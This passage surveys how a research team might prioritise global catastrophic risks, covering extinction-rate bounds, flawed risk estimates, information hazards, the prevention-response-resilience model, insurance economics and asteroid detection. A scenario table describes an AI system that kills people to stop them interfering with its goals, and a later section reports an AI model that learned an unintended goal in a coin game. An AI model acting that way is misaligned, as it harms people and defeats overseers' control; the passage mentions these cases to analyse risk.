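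*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, replies that many critics attack the informal version of the test. That is a fair defence of the formula, which has to be true because its terms cancel, but it doesn't help a team whose estimate of tractability is wrong. It also leaves out who is doing the work. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, and 80,000 Hours accepts that personal fit can make up to a 100-fold difference. Having a volcanologist on the team could matter more than an estimated four-to-one advantage.

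### Capping the size of a natural risk

Importance is often the easiest factor to check, because a team can sometimes show that a risk is small without studying it in detail. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, do this for all natural causes of extinction at once, including undiscovered ones.

One estimate of the yearly risk of human extinction starts from how long humans have already survived. If the chance of extinction each year is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Using the two million years since the genus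 *Homo* appeared, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Even if most species like ours died out early, the survivors would look back on an unbroken record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the bias raises the strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2, and the looser ones by less than 2. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly be those that developed science unusually fast, so they would see a short record rather than a long one. This reasoning fails only if science almost never develops early, which the researchers find implausible. Some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years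 before such behaviour became widespread.

Other evidence is consistent with the limits. The highest of the usual estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions happen more often, every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they don't usually kill everyone, since people in South Africa lived through one of the largest about 74,000 years ago. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* reports that tournament forecasters put the chance of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 at 0.0043%, about half of what the 1 in 870,000 limit would allow, and the chance of extinction from all causes at 1%.

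Suppose somebody proposes that the team study exploding stars. At today's population, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 from all natural causes combined equals an average of roughly 90,000 deaths a year. Exploding stars can account for only part of that, so an afternoon's work gives the team a ceiling for the importance score.

The ceiling applies only to extinction, so it doesn't rule out an eruption that kills a tenth of humanity. It also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how to use the ceiling for a natural danger that modern life has made worse. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of wiping out humanity must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

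### When a tiny probability is wrong

A team may also want to drop a risk because an expert has calculated that it is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

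Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious mistakes are common enough to make this a practical concern. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The error can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction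 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

Particle colliders are the best-known case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall. It did contain a flaw. It used the Earth's survival as evidence, but ignored that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom spotted this. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, but nobody could have known beforehand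 that correcting the flaw wouldn't reveal a danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once put the odds of a later collider causing a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10^40, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning makes everything look dangerous, even dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they argue, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. A bigger difficulty is that the answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nobody has good evidence about that chance. Even after the correction, a risk may not be a priority. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which is small next to most of the risks in the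 grid.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, so two would still apply if black holes didn't evaporate as physicists expect. Ord and colleagues also suggest having others repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to argue the opposite case. The "one in a million" limit on natural extinction also calls for caution, because it assumes that the model is right. The chance that the model is wrong is surely higher than one in a million, so much of the support for the limit comes from the evidence from fossils and other mammals.

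### When a pilot study pays

If these checks leave the question open, the team can spend some time on a pilot study of the new risk. Suppose it has 10 researcher-years, each worth 1 unit of good on its usual work. The pilot would take one of those years and produce no good itself, but has a 20% chance of finding work worth 3 units a year. The other nine years would be worth 27 units if the pilot succeeds and 9 if it fails. The expected total is 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.6 units, compared with 10 without the pilot.

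If the chance of success is p, the expected total is 9 × (1 + 2p), which equals 10 when p is about 5.6%. A pilot can therefore be a good bet even if it will probably fail. The break-even chance depends on the length of the pilot and the time left afterwards. A team with only three researcher-years would need a 25% chance of success for a one-year pilot to break even. The larger team would need only about 0.4% if a one-month pilot could settle the question.

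The sums assume that the pilot gives the right answer. Suppose a good subject passes the pilot only half the time and a worthless one passes a quarter of the time. With the same 20% chance that the subject is good, the expected total falls to 9 units, which is worse than with no pilot. The team should therefore decide before the pilot which findings would lead it to switch, and ask somebody with no stake in the new subject to judge them.

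In decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information is the most that anyone should give up for an answer. In this example, learning for free whether the new subject was good would raise the team's expected total from 10 units to 14, so perfect information is worth 4 units. A pilot that was always right could take up to about 2.9 years and still leave the team no worse off, on average, than carrying on as usual.

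*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied this idea to catastrophic risk. It compared a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion world food stockpile, using wide ranges for uncertain values. When Barrett counted only asteroids and comets, tracking was almost certain to be the better buy. When nuclear war was included, the stockpile was the better buy in about 80% of simulations, so a team that studied only asteroids would probably have chosen the wrong measure.

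Barrett estimated the value of perfect information at $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. The inputs were deliberately simple, and both figures are upper limits on what research could be worth. The $400 million figure is oddly high, because tracking was the best option in 99.9% of the simulations without nuclear war. Research could hardly have changed the decision, so a standard analysis would give it very little value. Barrett's formula, however, can assign value to research even when the choice stays the same.

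Barrett's advice is more useful to a small team than the dollar figures. Barrett recommends starting with rough ranges for many risks and measures, then adding detail where more information would be most valuable. A team of five researchers could spend two weeks on each of several gaps before spending a year on any of them.

According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute often worked in a similar way. It looked for overlooked subjects, tried to show that progress was possible, and moved on once others had taken them up. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, and AI became one of the institute's main subjects. At about the same time, the institute wound down its work on human enhancement because the likely impact looked minor. Sandberg worked there and describes its successes,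 so this history gives little idea of how often such explorations fail.

A failed pilot can be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models somebody who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Only good approaches can succeed, and they take longer when the problem is harder. A year without progress could therefore mean that the problem is too hard or that the team chose a bad approach. It is worth trying a second approach, if only briefly, before giving up on the subject.

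### Knowledge that could do harm

Studying a risk can increase it. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. A paper explaining how to make a virus resist existing vaccines poses this hazard, but a paper on supervolcanoes does not, because nobody can set one off.

Drawing attention to an uncovered risk can itself be dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. A team's grid could likewise draw an attacker to a certain kind of attack by showing that nobody has prepared a response to it.

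The best time to screen for such hazards is before a project starts. In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave key details out of the two papers, but by then the experiments were finished and many people knew about them. The board later changed its position, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

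Before a pilot, a team can ask who might misuse the results, whether those people would probably discover them anyway, and whether defenders would gain more than attackers. It should ask these questions again before sharing a draft, since the project may have produced unexpected findings. If the answers are worrying, the team can leave out the methods, show the findings only to people who could act on them, or drop the project.

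If ten groups find the same dangerous fact and each decides independently whether to publish it, the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them. A researcher who wants to publish should therefore consult others who understand the hazard, including someone outside the team, and hold back if most of them object.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes, and a risk that nobody is allowed to discuss is likely to stay uncovered. A team that expects to keep most of a project's results private should therefore lower its estimate of the project's value.

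## Comparing averting with coping for a single risk

A team that has settled on one risk still has to choose between averting the catastrophe and coping with it. The two can be compared, even though a better early-warning system and a store of food do very different things, because both lower the same probability in the three-layer scheme of prevention, response and resilience.

### The probability of getting past three layers

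Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probability p that a given risk causes human extinction by some date, such as 2100, and split it into three factors:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global despite the response, and e is the probability that resilience then fails and humanity dies out. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers failing, the formula holds even when one weakness, such as hostility between two governments, makes several layers fail together.

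Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so their product p is 1%. Halving any one factor lowers p to 0.5%. Cutting a factor by five percentage points lowers p to 0.9% if the factor is g, 0.75% if it is c and 0.5% if it is e, because five points is a tenth of g, a quarter of c and half of e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative reductions, by asking how many times people could halve each factor.

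A factor close to 1 can be the hardest to halve. A large asteroid would cause global damage almost at once, so g is close to 1, and nobody knows how to reduce it much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore put money into deflection, which lowers c, and food supplies, which lower e, but little into response.

The probability of extinction, p, is highest for risks that have a realistic chance of getting past every layer. A disease that is almost certain to appear but almost certain to stay local has a small p. The most worrying risk isn't always the best one to work on, because all three of its factors may be hard to reduce.

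### Which layer suits which kind of risk

Knowing how a risk would get past each layer helps us judge how far a factor could fall. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify every risk three times, once for each layer.

For prevention, the class depends on how the risk begins. Natural risks, such as asteroids, begin without any help from people. People cause the rest, and the class depends on how many people it takes and whether they expect the harm:

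| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| **Many people** | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

The line between few and many is somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, but most plausible risks need far fewer or far more than that. "Latent" here means harm that many people cause without knowing it, as with asbestos. Research on systemic risk uses the word slightly differently.

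Prevention differs between these classes of risk. Failsafe designs and safety routines help with accidents, and compulsory insurance can give whoever runs a dangerous activity a financial reason to be careful. Commons and conflict risks come from failures to cooperate, so they call for institutions that make cooperation easier. Nobody can design a safeguard against a specific unseen risk, so prevention has to rely on general caution in laboratories and companies that try new things, and on regular searches for new dangers. Holding people accountable for the risks they create helps with several classes, but it also gives them a reason to hide a danger that is already growing.

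Risks are classified for response by how their damage grows. A large risk, such as an asteroid, does global damage from the start. A leverage risk grows in a few big steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. This leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step could stop the catastrophe. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many small steps. It usually leaves the most opportunity to respond, and responding quickly matters a great deal. If cases doubled every five days, for example, a response that began ten days sooner would face a quarter as many cases.

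The response to some cascading risks still fails. The damage may make it harder for people to cooperate, or they may not notice it, as when a disease spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. It may also grow too fast for anyone to react, or so slowly that each generation leaves it to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the catastrophe shouldn't disable the plan for dealing with it, as a power cut would if officials kept their instructions for it only on a computer.

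For resilience, a risk's class depends on how the catastrophe would drive humanity extinct. In three classes, the catastrophe kills everyone directly. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, such as a gamma-ray burst that hits the whole planet. A vector risk travels with people, so it may miss submarine crews and isolated communities. In an agency risk, somebody deliberately tries to reach every survivor. The other two classes work indirectly. A habitat risk ruins the environment people depend on. A capability risk removes something a society needs to last, and extinction could then take hundreds or thousands of years.

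Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five scenarios:

| Scenario | How it begins | How it grows | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered disease | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
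| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Two of these scenarios are nuclear wars, and they call for different projects. A more reliable warning system could prevent a false alarm but not the escalation of a proxy war. In the proxy-war scenario, some people survive but never rebuild, and they are later killed by a danger that an advanced society could easily have avoided. They would have needed help recovering technology more than help getting food.

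The value of resilience work depends on how often a collapsed civilisation would recover, which is an open question. If recovery is unlikely, e is high even for catastrophes that leave many survivors, and raising the chance of recovery would help a lot. If recovery is nearly certain, a team should concentrate on the few risks against which resilience could fail in some other way.

### When to split a budget

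Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funding all three layers only when the total budget is large. This advice depends on how the cost of halving a factor changes with each further halving, as well as on p = c × g × e.

If the price of a halving stays constant within each layer, all the money should go to the cheapest layer, however large the budget is. In an invented example, a halving costs 1 unit in layer one, 3 in layer two and 9 in layer three. A budget of 20 spent entirely on layer one buys 20 halvings and cuts p to about a millionth of its starting value. The same budget divided equally among the layers buys fewer than 10 halvings and leaves p at about a thousandth of its starting value.

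Splitting spending between layers is worthwhile only when each further halving of a layer's probability costs more than the last. Suppose instead that spending x on a layer multiplies its probability by k/(k + x), where k is 1 for layer one, 3 for layer two and 9 for layer three. The first halving of a layer then costs k, since k/(k + k) is one half. The second costs 2k and the third 4k, so each halving costs twice as much as the one before.

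Spending a little more on a layer cuts p by a proportion of about 1/(k + x) per unit, so the next unit should go to the layer with the smallest k + x. At the start, k + x is 1, 3 and 9 for the three layers, so layer one gets the first 2 units, which raise its k + x to 3. Layers one and two then share the next 12 units equally, until k + x is 9 for both. Layer three gets money only after these first 14 units, and all three layers then share equally.

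| Budget | Layer one | Layer two | Layer three | p as a share of its start | The same if all goes to layer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8.3% | 11% |
| 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 0.3% | 2.0% |

In this example, funding every layer is worthwhile only once the budget reaches 14 units. With a budget of 2, dividing the money equally leaves p at 46% of its starting value, compared with 33% under the best allocation. With a budget of 20, an equal split leaves p at 2.3%, close to the best possible 2.0%. A large funder that doesn't know the values of k can therefore spread its money fairly safely, but a small one needs to find the cheapest layer.

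The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that reducing a factor from near 100% to 50% may be much harder than halving a smaller one. If so, successive halvings of that layer get cheaper at first. Spending a little on the layer would then be the worst choice, and a modest budget should either cover the expensive stage or go entirely to other layers.

A research team adds only a little to what others have already spent. Suppose that, in the same example, governments have already spent 10 units on layer one and nothing on the others. Another unit would cut p by 8% if spent on layer one, 25% on layer two and 10% on layer three. Layer one is now the worst place for the next unit, although it was the best place for the first. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' paper commented that people who work on existential and global catastrophic risk neglect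 response and resilience relative to prevention. If that is true of the team's risk, coping could be the better choice even if averting was cheaper at first.

The model's creators acknowledge that it also leaves out effects of one layer on another. They give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also slow research on a treatment that would stop it killing people. Moral hazard could have a similar effect. If a measure halved e but made governments careless enough to raise c by half, p would fall by only a quarter.

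### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) gave economists a simpler version of the same choice. Self-protection is spending that lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance is spending that lowers its size. For a firm worried about cyberattacks, firewalls and staff training are self-protection, while backups and recovery plans are self-insurance.

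Self-protection and self-insurance correspond roughly to averting and coping, but the terms can mislead anyone searching this literature. Courbage, Peter and colleagues use "prevention" for both in *Prevention and Precaution*. Ceci and Cretarola (2025), in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*, count smoke detectors as self-protection. A detector does nothing until a fire has started, but it lowers the chance of serious damage, so the label again depends on whether the fire or the damage counts as the loss.

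Halving either the chance of a loss or its size halves the expected loss, just as halving any factor halves p in the three-layer model. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would buy whichever halving was cheaper. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat worse average in return for less uncertainty. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always more on self-protection, which reduces its chance.

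The standard model, as set out by Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, helps to explain why. Somebody with wealth w spends x on self-protection, which lowers the probability q of losing an amount L. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

q(x) × u(w − x − L) + (1 − q(x)) × u(w − x)

Here u is the utility, or personal value, of ending up with a given amount of money. The person pays x in both outcomes, so if the loss happens anyway, they are poorer than if they had not tried to prevent it.

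Suppose a woman has $100 and faces a 10% chance of losing $90. Paying $5 to lower the chance to 4% would raise her average outcome from $91 to $91.40. But her worst outcome would fall from $10 to $5, so if she is cautious enough she will refuse. Now suppose the same $5 would instead reduce the possible loss from $90 to $40. Her average outcome would stay at $91 while her worst outcome rose from $10 to $55, so any risk-averse person would pay.

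Later work has mostly refined this result. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, by Hofmann and Peter, finds that when people can also save money, those who are more risk-averse always choose more self-insurance, but choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. That condition matters here because the yearly probability of a global catastrophe is small. But in *The Self-Protection Problem* (2025), Peter calls clean results on how self-protection responds to changed conditions "notoriously difficult" to derive, even when there is only one possible loss.

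These results imply that risk aversion gives a government a firm reason to prepare for coping but a less reliable reason to pay for averting. This applies when the loss is the number of deaths, which can be larger or smaller. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so a food store that keeps some people alive lowers the probability of extinction. Both averting and coping are then self-protection, and risk aversion doesn't clearly favour either.

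Ehrlich and Becker also considered insurance that people can buy. According to Ceci and Cretarola, this analysis implies that people who face higher premiums do more to limit the size of a loss but may do less to lower its probability. No insurer could pay out after a global catastrophe, so models without an insurance market are more relevant. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies the two ideas to countries that protect themselves without buying insurance, and reports a previously unrecognised tendency to misallocate the money spent on protection.

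Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, also leaves out insurance and asks when someone should pay for both kinds of protection. In the numerical examples, the person starts with a 30% chance of losing 1 unit. Spending can lower the chance to as little as 5% and the loss to as little as 0.2 units. The person wants to minimise the cost of protection plus a measure of the remaining risk, and the answer depends heavily on the measure used.

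Value-at-Risk is a common measure of risk. At the 90% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding. If the chance of any loss is 10% or less, Value-at-Risk is zero, however large the loss would be. Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, so even rare disasters increase it.

Chong proves that under Value-at-Risk the best plan is to do nothing, buy only self-protection, or buy only self-insurance. At the 85% level, Value-at-Risk doesn't count a loss whose chance is 15% or less, so the best plan in the example lowers the chance to 15% and leaves the size of the loss unchanged. At the 95% level, lowering the chance to 5% would cost too much, so the best plan leaves it at 30% and reduces the loss to 0.93.

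With Tail Value-at-Risk, the best plan can combine the two kinds of protection. When they compete for the same staff and money, so that more of one makes the other more expensive, the best plan at the 70% level lowers the chance of loss to about 24% and the loss to 0.98. When they share costs, as when one upgrade to a firm's computers makes both prevention and recovery cheaper, the best plan lowers the chance by about the same amount and the loss further, to 0.94. At the 99% level, the best plan is again self-insurance alone, because the chance of loss can't go below 5%, so the worst 1% of cases will all be losses however much the person spends on avoiding them.

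A compromise between averting and coping can also be worse than leaning toward one of them. Chong constructs a case with two equally good plans, one with more self-protection and the other with more self-insurance, in which a plan halfway between them is slightly worse than either.

The figures illustrate the mathematics and their proportions are not recommendations, but the difference between the two measures matters in practice. A ministry that plans only for events with at least a 1% chance each year is in effect using Value-at-Risk. It would spend nothing on a war with a yearly chance of 0.5%, even one that would kill half the population. A team that wants to influence such a ministry may have to change how officials measure risk before any argument about averting and coping can affect the budget.

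### Whether earlier layers deserve more

The three-layer model measures only the risk of extinction. Grilo (2024), in *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, argues that this may be the wrong measure, even for people who care mainly about the long-term future. Grilo would compare the expected value of saving a life in disasters of every size, including the indirect effects on later generations. Small disasters are much more likely than large ones, and the earlier layers deal with the small ones, so Grilo thinks it may be best to spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience. The same argument favours saving lives in normal times over saving them in catastrophes.

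The argument uses the ratio r of the population at the start of a year to the population at the end. If nine tenths of humanity died, r would be 10. Grilo makes three assumptions:

- The value of saving a life is proportional to r, so a life is worth ten times as much when only a tenth of people survive.
- The cost of saving a life doesn't depend on r.
- The probability that r exceeds a given value follows a power law, which means that it is proportional to r^(−a) for some constant a, called the tail index.

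The first assumption comes from an argument by Carl Shulman about rescuing a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when only about 7 million people were alive. Saving the child would have increased the population by a larger share than saving a child does now, and so brought all later growth forward slightly. Shulman estimated that the world would have reached its present state about 1/500,000 of a year sooner. With 7 billion people alive, that is worth 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the 20 years the child gained. The second assumption is a guess that two effects cancel. A severe catastrophe offers more opportunities to save lives, but preparing to use them is harder.

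Grilo calculates the tail index from the results of a forecasting tournament. The tournament's best forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 9.05%, and the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, at 1%. A power law through those two points has an index of 0.153. The experts gave 20% and 6%, which makes the index 0.0835.

Under a power law, the probability density at r (the probability per unit of r) is proportional to r^(−a − 1). Multiplying it by the value of a life, which is proportional to r, gives r^(−a), which shrinks as catastrophes get worse. When the surviving population is a thousandth as large, this product is 35% as high with the forecasters' index and 56% as high with the experts'. Grilo thinks the tournament exaggerated the risk of extinction, and Grilo's own estimate of 0.1% lowers the figure to 11.5%.

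Cotton-Barratt, replying under Grilo's post, thought the result depended largely on assuming a power law. Extinction would make r infinite, so a power law in r gives it zero probability. The largest events of some kinds are also bigger than a power law fitted to smaller ones would predict, because they have a different cause. Statisticians call these "dragon kings", and Cotton-Barratt thought a powerful new technology could produce one. Grilo answered that the tail can also be thinner than a power law, as it seems to be for solar storms and the deadliest wars.

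Grilo and Cotton-Barratt disagreed less about present dangers. Grilo puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Cotton-Barratt didn't find that unreasonable for the world as it is now, but thought almost all extinction risk came from new technology. Past wars and eruptions can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has data on catastrophes of the relevant size.

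Another commenter, Stan Pinsent, raised what looks like the more serious problem. Grilo had used a probability density to compare disasters of exact sizes, but real measures protect against a range of sizes. Pinsent used wars as an example. On the power law that Grilo uses for war deaths, which has an index of about 1.6, wars that kill 10 to 100 people cause about 250 times as many expected deaths as wars that kill 100,000 to a million, a far smaller ratio than the densities suggested. Pinsent had first calculated the ratio as 63, which Grilo corrected. Pinsent thought even 63 was too high because, judging by the 20th century, preventing wars between great powers should have come first. Grilo conceded that ranges may be the better way to think about measures against war.

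Pinsent suspected that the width of the ranges would also matter close to extinction. It does, and it reverses the result there. Take a catastrophe that leaves between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 people alive, and a worse one that leaves between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The forecasters' tail index makes the worse one 35% as likely. Under Grilo's first assumption, a life saved in it is worth 1,000 times as much, so being ready to save one life in the worse catastrophe is worth about 350 times as much as being ready to save one in the milder catastrophe. Being ready to save a life is worth more in the worse catastrophe for any tail index below 1, including all three of Grilo's. Saving a life in the worse catastrophe would have to cost about 350 times as much to restore the original conclusion, and the assumption that the cost is the same was only a guess.

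A third commenter, Denkenberger, listed benefits that counting lives saved could leave out. Saving people in a catastrophe might prevent the collapse of civilisation or a worldwide dictatorship, and might reduce the trauma that shapes the survivors' values. Grilo replied that the higher value given to those lives already accounts for such effects.

Grilo's advice about the layers doesn't depend on the power law, and Cotton-Barratt partly agreed with it. Cotton-Barratt wrote that the 2020 paper was explicitly about extinction, and that society as a whole should lean further towards response, and especially prevention, because these also protect many other things people value.

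An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that c and g are each 10% and e is 1%. A catastrophe that stays local kills 10 million people, one that becomes global kills another billion, and extinction kills the remaining 7 billion. The expected number of deaths is then 11.7 million. Halving c would avert 5.85 million of them, halving g would avert 5.35 million, and halving e would avert only 350,000, even though each would halve the probability of extinction. If the loss of all future generations makes extinction a thousand times as bad, the benefits are almost equal, at about 355 million for c and g and 350 million for e. A team that counts only deaths among people now alive would therefore need halving e through resilience to be about 17 times cheaper than halving c through prevention before choosing it. If the team gave future generations that much weight, it could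 choose whichever halving was cheapest.

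## What research on averting catastrophes contributes

Research can make a catastrophe less likely by detecting a hazard, by explaining how the hazard causes harm, by supplying a safeguard, or by changing the incentives of the people who create the danger. Protecting the ozone layer took all four. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join.

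Similar work is possible on the larger risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley recommend a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would sample wastewater and waterways for genetic material that is becoming more common. It could detect new diseases, even those for which nobody yet has a test. The safeguards they list include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Better methods of tracing an engineered germ to its maker would discourage attacks, because attackers would be more likely to be caught.

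Explaining a mechanism often takes the least money. Shulman and Thornley describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. Five researchers could run an experiment like this, or work out what an observatory would need to detect, even though they couldn't build the observatory.

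An observatory would detect a disease only after the disease had begun to spread, so observatories belong to the response layer of the three-layer scheme. Shulman and Thornley count them as prevention because the event they want to prevent is the death of at least 5 billion people.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

The search for near-Earth asteroids is one of the clearest successes in this field. In 1980 a group led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, after finding unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rock from that time. In 1992 a NASA panel proposed an international search, the Spaceguard Survey. Two years later, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks that amateur astronomers could see. In 1998 NASA took on the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across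 within ten years.

A telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and software picks out the dots that move against the stars. Astronomers then calculate each object's orbit and project it forward to see whether it will hit the Earth. NASA reached its goal a few years late, at a cost of about $70 million.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord reports how the search for asteroids changed the estimated risk. Astronomers had by then found about 95% of the roughly 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across. The chance of one that size hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. For the next century it is about 1 in 120,000, because none of the known asteroids is on course to hit. For asteroids over 10 kilometres across, the estimate fell from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million.

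These figures describe what astronomers learned from the survey, not a reduction in the danger itself. The survey's protective value lay in the small chance of finding an asteroid on a collision course with decades left to deflect it. Suppose, for illustration, that an impact would kill 800 million people. At odds of 1 in 6,000 per century, the expected loss is about 133,000 lives a century. If the survey finds 95% of the asteroids in time, and space agencies deflect half of those that threaten the Earth, it saves about 63,000 lives on average, or one for every $1,100 spent. That excludes the cost of a deflection mission, which would arise only if one were needed.

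Few other risks are as easy to work on. There were few large asteroids to find, they follow predictable orbits, and, unlike terrorists, they don't try to avoid detection. Anyone could also check whether NASA had met its target. Even so, returns diminished as the search moved to smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres by 2020. These are far more numerous, harder to see and individually less dangerous, and NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline.

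### What averting is worth to a government

Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on averting catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in each decade, that is 1.85% per decade.

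If fewer than 9 billion people are alive, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion kills more than five ninths of them. An average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The measures they recommend would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume these measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. To put a price on those lives, they use the value of a statistical life, which American agencies derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average.

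They then discount the benefit, because it comes later than the cost. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| | Cautious inputs | Inputs they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | 1.6 | 20 |

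About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. With the cautious inputs, the benefit to them alone would be worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

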